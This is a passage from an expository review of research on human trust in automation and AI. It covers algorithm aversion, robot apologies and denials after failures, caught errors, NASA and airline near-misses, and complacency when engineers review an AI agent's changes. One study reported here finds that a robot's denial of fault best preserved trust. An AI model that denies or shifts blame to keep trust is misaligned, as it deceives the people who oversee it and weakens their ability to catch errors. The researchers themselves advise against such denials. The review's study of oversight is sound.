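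Danger seems to affect trust mainly once a system has a bad record. Raeth and Reising report that in an experiment Riley published in 1994, danger had no effect on trust until the automation had failed twice. In their own model for fighter pilots, danger limits the recovery of trust. They say this is partly conjecture, and many formulas other than the one they chose would produce such a limit.

### Algorithm aversion

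A drop in trust does the most harm when the alternative to the system is worse. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

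A common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and people to be fallible, so the same mistake is more surprising in a machine. The finding differs from an ordinary loss of trust because it involves comparing the model with another forecaster. Thinking less of a model after it errs is reasonable, but abandoning it for a forecaster who errs more costs money.

Later experiments suggest that the aversion depends on having seen the errors. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This does not contradict the earlier result, because their participants generally had no feedback on how accurate the advice was. In 2021 Berger and colleagues found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they did not know, but relied less on the algorithm after seeing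 both kinds err. This effect disappeared when the adviser visibly improved with practice.

These findings do not support the broader claim that people dislike algorithms in general. Neither later experiment exactly repeated the original, and both involved advice or forecasts that people could accept or reject. An operator who has to keep a plant running may have no human forecaster to rely on instead.

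### Apologies, explanations, promises and denials

Trust can recover simply because the system works again. Trust repair means trying to speed up that recovery through what the system communicates after a failure. In Naderi and colleagues' experiment, trust in the robot was 65.3 out of 100 before anyone had worked with it, and 76.5 after it had delivered a brick and displayed a happy face. When the robot then failed, trust fell to 57.0. The robot displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, which raised trust to 65.6 and recovered 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 and rose to 61.8 after the apology, recovering 38% of the loss.

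Every participant received the apology, so nobody knows how much trust would have returned without it. Some of the rise could have come from a few minutes passing, or from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see. Ratings of the robot's warmth after the fetching task rose above their starting level, but ratings of its competence only partly recovered.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) compared four messages that a robot gave after a failed delivery: a short explanation, a long explanation that included a remedy, an apology with a promise, and a denial. Participants in an online hospital simulation could send the robot to deliver medicine by itself or steer it by remote control. The researchers inferred trust from these choices, not from ratings alone, using a statistical model in which each person's trust is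 either high or low. The table shows the estimates.

| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

A denial was best at preserving existing trust, perhaps because it gave people something else to blame. Only the long explanation had much effect on people whose trust was already low. A successful delivery was twice as effective, with a 21% chance of turning low trust into high.

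These estimates come from 16 people who made 60 choices each. The robot failed on a quarter of its deliveries, so even if everyone had sent it every time, each message would have followed only about 60 failures. The gap between the two explanations could easily be noise. The study also had no condition in which the robot said nothing, so although the table ranks the messages, we can't tell from it whether any of them works better than silence. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault.

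Results on trust repair in general are mixed. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) attributes this to a lack of theory and calls the field's present approach "not sustainable". Repeated violations probably weaken any effect that repair has. Kalluri cites work by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four repair strategies fully restored people's view of a robot after three violations.

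### Better calibrated, or only higher?

A repair message can give people good reason to expect fewer failures, for example when a robot truthfully reports that a smudge on its camera caused the mistake and that a member of staff has cleaned the lens. It is also mildly reassuring that the robot recognised its mistake, because a robot that can detect its own errors may be able to stop some of them. An apology on its own shows little more than this recognition.

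In the hospital simulation, the robot gave this explanation about the lens and added that the mistake would not happen again. But its success rate stayed at 75% whatever it told people, so any trust the messages preserved or restored did not reflect an improvement in the robot.

Participants earned 50 points when the robot delivered successfully on its own, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for steering it themselves. At a 75% success rate, sending the robot on its own earned an average of 12.5 points (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100), less than half of what steering earned. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to break even with steering. Participants with high trust sent it on at least nine deliveries in ten, and those with low trust still sent it on about half. Judged by points alone, everyone relied on the robot too much, and the messages that best repaired trust made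 this worse. However, steering took time and effort that weren't counted in the score, so some participants may have been willing to accept fewer points to avoid it.

Trust was similarly puzzling among the students who worked with Naderi and colleagues' robot. After they had seen it succeed twice and fail twice, their trust stood at 61.0, only 4.3 points lower than when they had only a written description. This can't prove that they trusted the robot too much, but the apology was best at restoring their sense of the robot's warmth, the part of trust that has the least to do with whether the next brick will arrive.

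Kalluri's simulation shows that trust can, in principle, be high even when performance is poor. In one scenario, simulated workers had an average trust of 73.2 in robots that completed only 33.4% of their tasks, the highest trust and the lowest success rate of any scenario. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions, including continual trust repair, and don't measure how often this happens in real teams.

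The students in the space capsule got no apology. Their trust in the aid recovered slowly, and they kept checking its work, which is closer to good calibration than a quick return to high trust ratings. Neither robot experiment shows whether a repair message can lead to similar calibration, because neither made the promised fix real for some participants and false for others, then compared how much the two groups trusted the system.

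## Does trust fall less when an error is caught in time?

Yang and colleagues begin their paper with two invented patients whom a diagnostic system wrongly rates at very low risk of colon cancer. One worries anyway, pays for an examination through his insurance, and has the growths removed in time. The other can't afford the examination and develops cancer. By the benchmark set out earlier, both should lose the same amount of trust in the system. People in the experiment came fairly close to this, as an error they caught lowered their trust about three quarters as much as one that led them to a wrong answer.

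### Forty memory tests with a fallible aid

Yang and colleagues showed 75 people 150 pictures for two seconds each, then made the memory task harder by having them write about famous people for four minutes. In each of 40 trials, participants saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An automated aid recommended one of the two, and participants gave a final answer. After learning whether that answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid on a slider scored from 0 to 100. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

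Participants chose between only two pictures, so anyone who learned whether their final answer was right could work out whether the aid had been right. A participant who kept a right answer when the aid disagreed therefore learned as much about the aid as one who switched to the aid's wrong answer.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right (error caught) | −3.7 |
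| Right | Wrong | Wrong (error followed) | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |

The first row shows an error that participants caught from their own memory. Trust in the aid still fell by 3.7 points, so people did not find the catch reassuring. Making up for that loss would take about three correct recommendations of the kind that only confirmed a right answer, which raised trust by 1.2 points each. Making up for an error that the participant followed would take about four.

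The 1.3-point gap between the first two rows is modest (d = 0.36, conventionally between a small and a medium effect), but it could add up. An aid that is right 70% of the time makes 12 errors in 40 trials. If the changes simply accumulated, someone who caught all 12 errors would end up trusting the same aid about 16 points more than someone who followed all 12.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to outcome bias, but the ending was not the only difference. A participant who followed wrong advice had also given up a right answer because of it. In the third row the ending was just as bad, but the aid had only agreed with an answer that was already wrong, and trust fell by 4.2 points. That is closer to the cost of a caught error than to the 5.0 points for an error that misled someone. Some of what looks like outcome bias may therefore be annoyance at being misled. (The difference between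 4.2 and 5.0 was itself only marginally significant.)

Participants also partly chose which errors they caught. They presumably kept their own answer when they felt sure of it or already doubted the aid. When they followed the aid, they presumably trusted it more, so their trust had further to fall. Yang and colleagues compared the same people's reactions to both kinds of error, which rules out lasting differences between trusting and sceptical people as an explanation, but not changes in a person's trust from one trial to the next. An experiment that blocked some wrong advice at random would be more convincing.

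The setting also differed greatly from most supervision. The participants were 23 years old on average, a wrong answer cost them at most part of a bonus of up to $5, and they reported their trust on a single slider. They also learned the result within seconds. An engineer who approves a bad change often doesn't find out that quickly, so at work an error that gets through may not reduce trust until somebody finds it.

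### Near-misses on wheels

Vehicle experiments add some real or apparent danger. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) describes trials in which Jaguar Land Rover had people ride alone in a self-driving pod at about 6 miles an hour, with an emergency stop button. On one of nine four-minute laps, the pod drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped abruptly about 15 centimetres away, and lost power five seconds later. The wall was a fabric sheet and the stop was planned, but the passengers learned this only afterwards.

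The incident came on the first lap for 25 people and on the fifth lap for another 25. Trust fell by about the same amount in both groups. It recovered at once in the fifth-lap group, and by lap 7 it was higher than before the incident, while the first-lap group took about seven laps to return to its starting level. After nine laps, both groups reported the same level of trust.

The final ratings make sense, because one incident in nine laps is the same evidence whether it happens early or late. The speeds of recovery are harder to justify. Passengers' trust recovered slowly after the early incident and quickly after the late one, the reverse of what the counting method predicts. With no prior information, an incident on the first lap raises the estimated failure rate from 50% to 67%, and one good lap brings it back to 50%. An incident on the fifth lap raises the estimate from 17% to 29%,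 and bringing it back to 17% takes five good laps, when only four remained.

Proctor suggests that the earlier good laps had shown the late group what the pod could do, so they took the stop for a momentary glitch. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance, since these were small pilot studies and the two groups took part in separate trials. The ratings also don't show whether passengers saw the stop as a caught error, in which the pod's brakes had saved them, or as a lucky escape, in which the pod had broken down just in time.

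Ebinger and colleagues also found that the timing of a failure made little difference to the initial drop in trust. When their simulated car swerved into the next lane, trust fell by 31% among the 20 drivers who experienced this early in the drive and by 35% among the 20 who experienced it late, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All 40 had already completed two drives, so even the early failure was not their first experience of the automation.

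Milder warning signs may also have lowered trust in one of those earlier drives. In heavy rain, the car drifted towards the lane marking four times without crossing it, and the drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well the drive went. Their trust averaged 3.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 on a sunny drive with no drifting. Because the rain, the money and the drifting came together, it is unclear how much the drifting contributed.

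*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) covers more near-misses but is less informative about trust after an error. The researchers analysed videos of 25 drivers in eight simulated near-misses, in which an experimenter steered another car into the driver's path at a junction or a motorway merge. The drivers' hands moved very slightly up the steering wheel around the time of the collision alert. The researchers read this as a loss of trust, but it could equally have been readiness to steer.

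Some of these drivers were told to keep their hands on the wheel, while others were told only to be ready to take over. The first group held their hands higher, as expected, but the two groups gave similar trust ratings. The danger came from the other car, not from an error by the automation, so drivers had no particular reason to trust the automation less.

None of these vehicle studies included a crash for comparison. The pod trials and the swerving-car study show that trust can fall sharply when nobody is hurt, but they don't show whether it would have fallen further after a collision.

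### When an AI catches a person's mistakes

In two studies from 2026, a person made the mistakes and an AI caught them. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human advisor. In half the versions, the advisor overlooked an invalid course. Depending on the version, the advisor then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI to check the plan, or received an automatic warning from an AI monitoring the conversation. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

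The advisor still lost trust. With no AI involved, participants' average trust in the advisor was 84.6 out of 100 without a mistake and 63.9 with one. When the advisor asked the AI to check, the averages were 83.3 and 67.3. The study found no statistically significant difference between the versions, although the average drop was smaller with the AI's help. Opinions also varied more after a mistake, so some participants were evidently more forgiving than others. Trust in the AI did not differ detectably between participants who had seen it catch a mistake and those who had not.

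In a follow-up, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people watch a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot and imagine they were the patient. The technician made either two errors or none, and corrected any errors with the help of a reference book or an AI. Every scan succeeded in the end. In the two studies combined, participants rated their trust in experts who made errors at 68.2 on average, compared with 79.3 for experts who made none. The errors had no detectable effect on trust in the AI.

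Kim and colleagues point out that they did not test whether an expert's errors damage trust in the expert more than trust in the AI. They found an effect on trust in the expert and did not find one on trust in the AI, but that does not prove that the two effects differ. The AI's ratings may have moved in opposite directions in the two studies. In the ultrasound study, all six averages were slightly higher when the AI had caught errors, by 0.1 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The combined effect was almost exactly zero, so the ratings must have been slightly lower after catches in the advising study.

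The AI's role also affected the technician's reputation. Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when the AI monitored the scan automatically, 5.0 when the technician had to ask for its help, and 4.6 when the technician had only the book. A technician who made two errors under automatic monitoring received a higher average trust rating (73.7) than one who made none but kept consulting the book (69.3), though with fewer than 30 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. In written comments, some participants saw asking the AI as a sign of inexperience, while others thought it conscientious.

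### Who gets the credit, and who gets the blame?

Participants in the ultrasound study had some reason to think better of an AI that caught errors. If they knew nothing about its catch rate beforehand, two catches out of two would raise their estimate from 50% to 75%. Correctly approving two good scans shows only that the AI didn't raise a false alarm. In the advising paper, Kim and colleagues suggest that a visible correction shows both that the process can recover from errors and that the expert needed correcting. Participants seem to have taken more notice of the second. They also had little basis for judging the AI, because it was always right and they never saw how it reached its conclusions.

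People's trust in an AI may rise more when it corrects their mistake than when it confirms their right answer. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points on a 100-point scale when it led participants to change a wrong answer, and by 1.2 when it agreed with a right one. This does not contradict the advising and ultrasound studies, because the 0.7-point difference would be about 0.04 points on their seven-point scales, far too small to detect in those studies.

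Unlike operators, the people in those two studies could neither check the work nor step in. An engineer who reviews an AI agent's changes has the role that the AI had in the studies, which was to catch someone else's errors. Neither study tested whether the pattern holds with the roles reversed. If it does, the agent will lose trust for errors that the engineer catches, and onlookers will give the engineer little credit for catching them.

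Blame may also depend on whether a machine or a person made the mistake. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, in *Should AI be allowed to break the law?* (2026), presented people with traffic scenarios in which a self-driving car or a human driver used discretion, for example by straddling a solid line to let an ambulance pass. When the manoeuvre was illegal, participants blamed the car more than a human driver who had done the same thing, and trusted it less. The outcome of the manoeuvre could also raise or lower their general acceptance of self-driving cars. Participants judged imagined events and were not supervising anything, so the study is weak evidence about how a reviewer would react to an error they had just caught.

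### Do catches make reviewers too confident?

Catching an error may also change how confident operators are in their own ability. Yang and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in their first answer on every trial, but do not report whether confidence rose after a catch. They cite earlier experiments in which people relied on whichever they trusted more, the automation or their own ability. By that logic, operators should do more of the work themselves after a catch that lowers their trust in the system and raises their self-confidence.

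But confidence in doing a job is different from confidence in supervising it. An engineer who believes they always spot bad changes may give the agent harder tasks and read its work more quickly, and so rely on it more even though they trust it less than before.

A reviewer's record of catches is poor evidence of how reliably they catch errors, because reviewers learn of their catches immediately but of their misses late or never. Suppose an agent makes ten errors. A careful reviewer catches nine, a careless one catches five, and neither learns about the rest. If both initially consider every catch rate equally likely, the careful reviewer will estimate theirs at 91% (10/11) and the careless one at 86% (6/7). If they had also learned of their misses, the estimates would be 83% and 50%.

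## Why do people and organisations read near-misses as successes?

Reviewers can't learn from a missed error if nobody tells them about it. But people often fail to learn even from lucky escapes they know about, because they judge the event by its harmless ending. Most research on this concerns spacecraft, hurricanes and airlines, and hardly any involves automation. The near-misses studied are mostly lucky escapes, which is what "near-miss" means below.

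### The manager who got lucky

Dillon and Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the fictional project manager of an unmanned spacecraft. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft happened to be at an angle to the sun that let it keep transmitting data. In a third, the angle was unlucky and the mission failed. Participants rated the manager similarly after the near-miss and the success, but significantly differently after the failure.

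The manager made the same decisions in all three cases. The near-miss was more like the failure than the success, since the flaw had caused trouble in both and only the angle of the sun differed. Participants nevertheless grouped it with the success, which is a clear case of outcome bias. An organisation that rates its managers this way will reward some for being lucky, and neither the manager nor the organisation will look into the skipped review.

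A second set of studies tested whether near-misses also change what people do. In one, participants directed a Mars rover and decided whether to drive on or stay put. The forecast gave a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and driving through such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of this group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

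Driving carried a 38% chance of losing the rover (0.95 × 0.40). If the 40% figure was exact, the earlier storms did not change that risk. A participant who treated it as an estimate could reasonably have lowered it a little. For example, three more storms without damage would lower an estimate based on ten past storms to 31%, and one based on a hundred to 39%.

Dillon and Tinsley found that this explanation did not fully account for the results. People felt safer after a near-miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They suggest that people form the feeling by association and the estimate by applying rules. A participant could therefore repeat the 40% figure correctly and still feel safe, because every storm they had heard about had done no harm.

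Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes the riskier choices to base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how often such things generally go wrong. On this account, people neglect the base rate more when they think about an event in concrete detail, because they focus on the particulars of the case instead. Under both explanations, people may know the probability but fail to use it, in which case repeating it to them is unlikely to help much.

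### Resilient and vulnerable near-misses

Not every near-miss makes people feel safer. Suppose a hurricane passes over a house without damaging it, but blows down a tree that crushes the neighbour's empty car. The homeowner can conclude that the house stands up well to hurricanes, or that the tree could easily have fallen the other way.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) showed that people's interpretation of a near-miss affects what they do next. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near-miss) underestimated later dangers and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near-miss) were more willing to take precautions. The pattern held in decisions about evacuating a house, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

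Expertise does not seem to stop people from reading near-misses as signs of resilience. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin found in 2011 that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after near-misses involving floods or hurricanes. In one study, people who knew about a near-miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. In another, about evacuation, the near-miss had a strong effect even when the researchers varied the stated probability of hurricane damage. This fits the view that near-misses change how dangerous a hazard feels more than how likely people think it is.

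A vulnerable near-miss may only cancel the false reassurance that a resilient one gives. Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, points out that people who hear about a vulnerable near-miss are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear about none. Dillon and Tinsley (2015) found much the same in a later hurricane experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*. People took fewer precautions after reading about a harmless near-miss than after reading about one with obvious damage or about none. Tinsley and colleagues' finding that vulnerable near-misses encourage precaution therefore holds mainly in comparison with resilient ones.

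In the same experiment, participants were equally willing to take risks whatever they had read, but those who had read about a harmless near-miss were more optimistic in general, which helped to explain why they took fewer precautions. A second experiment tested whether messages about the hazard's risks could offset the effect of a near-miss. Dillon elsewhere doubts that facts about costs and probabilities are enough, because people judge the same facts differently depending on the near-misses they have experienced. People who have experienced a resilient near-miss may also need to hear about the harm that could follow.

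Pride is another reason people prefer the resilient reading. Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012) quotes Tinsley as saying that people like to credit past events to what they controlled instead of to chance, to protect their egos. Some people are also more inclined to the resilient reading than others. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire that measures this tendency. The researchers developed it with 298 people recruited online, and the scores predicted how people responded to an imagined near-miss. Two engineers could therefore draw opposite lessons from the same incident log. Dillon notes that nobody has yet studied which reading a group adopts when its members have to decide together.

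Whole groups can also interpret the same event differently. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the reactor was badly damaged, but very little radiation escaped and nobody died. Sandman says the public saw a serious accident, while the industry saw a false alarm that proved how safe nuclear power was. He suspects most safety professionals would call it a near-miss.

Nearly all of these experiments asked people about imagined events. Evidence from real storms is less clear. In 1996, some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed them and struck North Carolina. Dillon describes a study by Dow and Cutter, which found that this unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. The study tested for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a warning because the last one was a false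 alarm. Finding a weak effect of that kind doesn't rule out a stronger effect among people who watched a storm pass over their own house.

### Normalisation of deviance at NASA

An organisation can keep reading near-misses as successes for years. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. Engineers had found heat damage to an O-ring as early as 1981, after the shuttle programme's second flight, although the design did not allow for any.

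In a 1996 book, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called what happened next the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found unexpected erosion, studied it, and concluded that the joint had enough margin to tolerate it. The next launches succeeded, and erosion of that size came to seem normal. When slightly worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan stresses that NASA staff were mostly following the rules, even as they came to accept damage the design was meant to prevent. Stricter obedience to procedure would therefore not have stopped them.

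The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, gave an example of this reasoning. In tests, a ring failed when cut to a certain depth. On one flight, a ring eroded to a third of that depth, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong, not evidence of safety.

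The second ring in each joint made it easier to see these events as caught errors. NASA had formally stopped counting on that ring as a reliable backup in 1982, but the staff who kept approving launches still relied partly on it.

Something similar happened with foam strikes before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* contrasts the responses to two incidents. After the shuttle *Atlantis* lost a piece of foam at launch in 2002 and returned safely, NASA did little to investigate. After *Columbia* suffered the same fault and broke up, investigators went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. The loss of *Columbia* proved how much damage the foam could do, but the fault was already evident from the *Atlantis* launch.

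Hayadan's *What your company can learn from NASA tragedies* reports at least seven earlier launches with this failure. That is far fewer than the 65 missions with foam strikes mentioned earlier, probably because the lower figure covers only the largest pieces. The difference matters because dozens of harmless strikes by small pieces are weak evidence about what a large piece will do.

### Which events do organisations learn from?

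If organisations treat near-misses as successes, they should learn less from them than from failures. *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied how organisations that launch rockets learn from success and failure. According to strategy+business, the data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. The paper also estimated that organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures after a year, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

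These figures are less reliable than they look. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* examines the usual method in this field, which predicts whether each attempt will fail from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. The paper applied the method to simulated records in which every attempt had a 1% chance of failing regardless of earlier results, so no learning could have occurred. The method still usually found statistically significant effects. In one record of 1,000 attempts with six failures, each past failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points.

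The error comes from how the counts build up. If we group the attempts by the number of earlier failures, every group except perhaps the last is a run of successes that ends with a failure. Within each of these groups, the failure comes when the count of successes is highest, so the method produces an estimate that successes make failure more likely. Because the true risk is constant, the method offsets this with an estimate that failures make failure less likely. The statistical behaviour of such running totals also makes the standard significance tests unreliable.

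*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that used this kind of model, but does not reanalyse their data. Extra variables in a model can weaken the bias, so Madsen and Desai's conclusion may still be right. The paper also applied a better method to liver transplants, examining how the outcome of one operation affected the next few. It found little evidence that surgeons learned from failures. In some versions of the analysis, a failure was associated with a higher chance of another.

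Blame can stop organisations from learning even from plain failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, on what executives told her. They thought perhaps 2% to 5% of the failures in their companies were truly blameworthy, but said 70% to 90% were treated as if they were. As a result, many failures go unreported. A near-miss is easier to hide, because there is no damage to explain.

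Airlines are a demanding test because they already investigate near-misses thoroughly. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, examined whether US airlines became safer after different kinds of event. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near-misses only when the signs of danger were obvious.

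Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines learned from near-misses of kinds that had caused accidents before, such as fires on board and ice on the wings, but not from those that had not yet caused one, such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary. Madsen said that airlines still pay more attention to near-misses than any other industry. The researchers' suggestions included looking again at events that airlines once considered unacceptable but that now happen often, which is a way to search for normalised deviance.

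The airline results may apply to caught errors as well as lucky escapes. Georgetown University quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of an incident, which covers any occurrence short of an accident that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". That would include a fault that the crew notices and corrects.

Airlines may also have been setting sensible priorities, since an event that has never led to an accident is probably less dangerous than a fire. But rare accidents need a combination of faults that may not have occurred together yet, and an airline that investigates only after the first accident learns too late to prevent it.

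Leaders can change how many near-misses their staff notice. Design World reports on a study of NASA, which Madsen co-wrote, in which staff recognised more near-misses when the agency emphasised a project's significance and when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. In experiments, MBA students and NASA managers also examined near-misses more critically after brief messages about accountability, the importance of the project or the need to avoid risk.

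According to Hayadan, *Columbia* took off when NASA's reported near-miss rate was among its lowest. Given the foam strikes, staff had probably stopped recording events that no longer surprised them, but a manager looking only at the rate could have thought that the shuttle had become safer. Similarly, a rise in reported near-misses after leaders start to talk about safety may be a good sign, because staff may be reporting events they would previously have ignored.

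### Can a near-miss be good evidence of safety?

Sandman argues that reassurance after a near-miss can be rational, depending on what people already know, whereas the researchers tend to treat it as a mistake. If a chemical tank has nearly exploded several times, a safety professional who knows that roughly one such event in 20 ends in an explosion will see each one as a warning. Workers who don't know the ratio learn something about it each time the tank doesn't explode. After hundreds of these events, they can reasonably conclude that the tank's defences work and that the events were never very near to disaster.

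By the same reasoning, a caught error can be reassuring when little is known about the barrier, as the earlier calculation showed. This reasoning doesn't excuse the participants in the Mars rover study, who were given the probability of damage, or those in the hurricane study who knew the stated probability and still reacted to the near-miss. It is a better defence of managers and engineers at work, who rarely have such a figure.

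A long record of harmless events justifies confidence only while conditions stay the same. Sandman gives the example of nurses who have often broken infection-control rules without anyone falling ill. They learn that they can break the rules safely, which is true for most of the infections they encounter but not for Ebola. *Challenger* took off at 36°F, about 15 degrees colder than any earlier launch, so even a perfect record would have been poor evidence that this launch would be safe.

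People can also be too alarmed by near-misses. Sandman describes two versions of the gambler's fallacy. Some people think a run of near-misses means an accident is overdue, and others think it means their luck will continue. If the events are independent and the risk is known, the run gives no reason to think an accident is more or less likely.

A more serious problem with the case studies is that investigators search for warnings after a disaster, but nobody searches the records of projects that ended well in the same way. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen draw attention to small failures that do no immediate harm and that most people never think of as near-misses. They state, in a passage reproduced in Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019), that multiple near-misses preceded every disaster and business crisis they studied. But as Sandman notes, investigators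 who look for warnings after a disaster almost always find some.

Suppose that 5 of 100 projects end in disaster and that all 5 had near-misses beforehand. If 76 of the 95 safe projects also had near-misses, a project with near-misses has about a 6% chance of disaster (5/81), hardly more than the average of 5%. If only 10 of the safe projects had them, the chance is 33% (5/15). Near-misses preceded every disaster in both cases, so that fact alone isn't enough to judge whether a near-miss is much of a warning.

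The *Challenger* launch decision shows that the warning in near-misses may be visible only when they are compared with uneventful cases. On the night before the launch, engineers worried that cold would stop the O-rings from sealing. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and because damage had occurred in both warm and cold weather, temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission that investigated the accident later included the flights without damage. Only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer had shown heat damage to the rings, while every colder launch had shown some.

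Selection is less of a problem for the experiments, because the researchers decided who would hear about a near-miss. The experiments are good evidence that people misread lucky escapes, but neither they nor the case studies can show how often those misreadings lead to disasters.

### From hurricanes to automation

We cannot infer from the research on hazards how far an operator's trust in a machine will fall after a near-miss. A hurricane that changes course has not made an error, and a homeowner who feels safer afterwards has not come to trust the hurricane. Participants' ratings of the project manager are closer to trust, because participants were judging how well someone did a job. But the manager was a person, and the participants' own work did not depend on the manager.

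Those ratings suggest that operators might think no worse of a system after a lucky escape. But in the automation experiments described earlier, trust fell when people caught an aid's errors and when a self-driving pod stopped just short of a wall. One possible reason for the difference is that these people saw the machine go wrong, while the participants at NASA read about a flaw in a story that ended well. The pod's abrupt stop was also frightening, which perhaps made it easier to see as a disaster that almost happened. In any case, the experiments on caught errors do not contradict Dillon and Tinsley's, because theirs concerned lucky escapes.

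Of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, the Mars rover study comes closest to testing a decision about automation, but its participants were deciding whether to risk a storm, and the rover had made no mistake. *Modeling risk perception for mars rover supervisory control* compared how operators supervised NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover before and after they discovered damage to its wheels. It identified the distance driven and the use of autonomous driving as sensitive to changes in perceived risk, which links perceived risk to reliance on an automated system. However, the wheel damage was real harm, so the comparison doesn't show how the operators would have reacted to a near-miss.

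The effect on precautions probably does carry over. Deciding whether to keep a barrier is much like deciding whether to buy flood insurance, because in both cases somebody gives up time or money now to guard against a harm that didn't happen last time. After the quiet weekend at the online shop, the engineer may trust the agent less because it wrote a bad change, but worry less about unreviewed changes because this one did no damage. A questionnaire about trust in the agent would measure only the first reaction. To separate the two, an experiment would have to randomly vary whether the same automation error ends in a catch, a lucky escape or harm, and then measure trust in the system, confidence in the barrier and how much checking people do.

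## What happens when errors go unnoticed and come to light late?

After a near-miss, somebody knows that the system made a mistake, but an operator has no reason to react to an error that nobody has noticed. If an engineer at the online shop approves a change that stores the wrong amounts, no alarm goes off, nobody complains and the shop keeps taking orders, just as if the change had been correct. Until somebody finds the error, this apparent success can raise the engineer's trust in the agent that made the change.

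### How one silent error can hide the next

The engineer takes the unnoticed error for a success and trusts the agent slightly more, so they read its next changes less closely. They are then more likely to miss the next error, which they will also take for a success.

The engineer is becoming complacent. A related fault is automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid's advice instead of looking carefully at the evidence. Mosier and Skitka introduced the concept in 1996. Automation bias can lead to a commission error, in which the operator follows wrong advice. Complacency often causes commission errors, but operators also make them after checking everything.

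Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), describe two opposing feedback loops. Correct advice raises people's trust, and they put less effort into checking. If this has no bad consequences, they check even less, which other researchers have called learned carelessness. A failure that people notice lowers their trust and makes them check more, but a silent error affects them in the same way as correct advice.

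Suppose an agent gets 4 of its 100 changes wrong every month, and the engineer spots half of the errors in the changes they read. In the first month they read all 100 changes and find two errors. That seems few, so they read half of the changes the next month and find one error. Then they read only a quarter, and find one error every other month on average. Known errors have fallen by three-quarters, while unnoticed errors have risen from 2 a month to 3.5. If the engineer had divided the errors found by the changes read, they would have got an average of 2% throughout and seen that the agent had not improved. They still would not have known that they were missing half of the errors in the changes they read.

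### Does checking really fall as trust rises?

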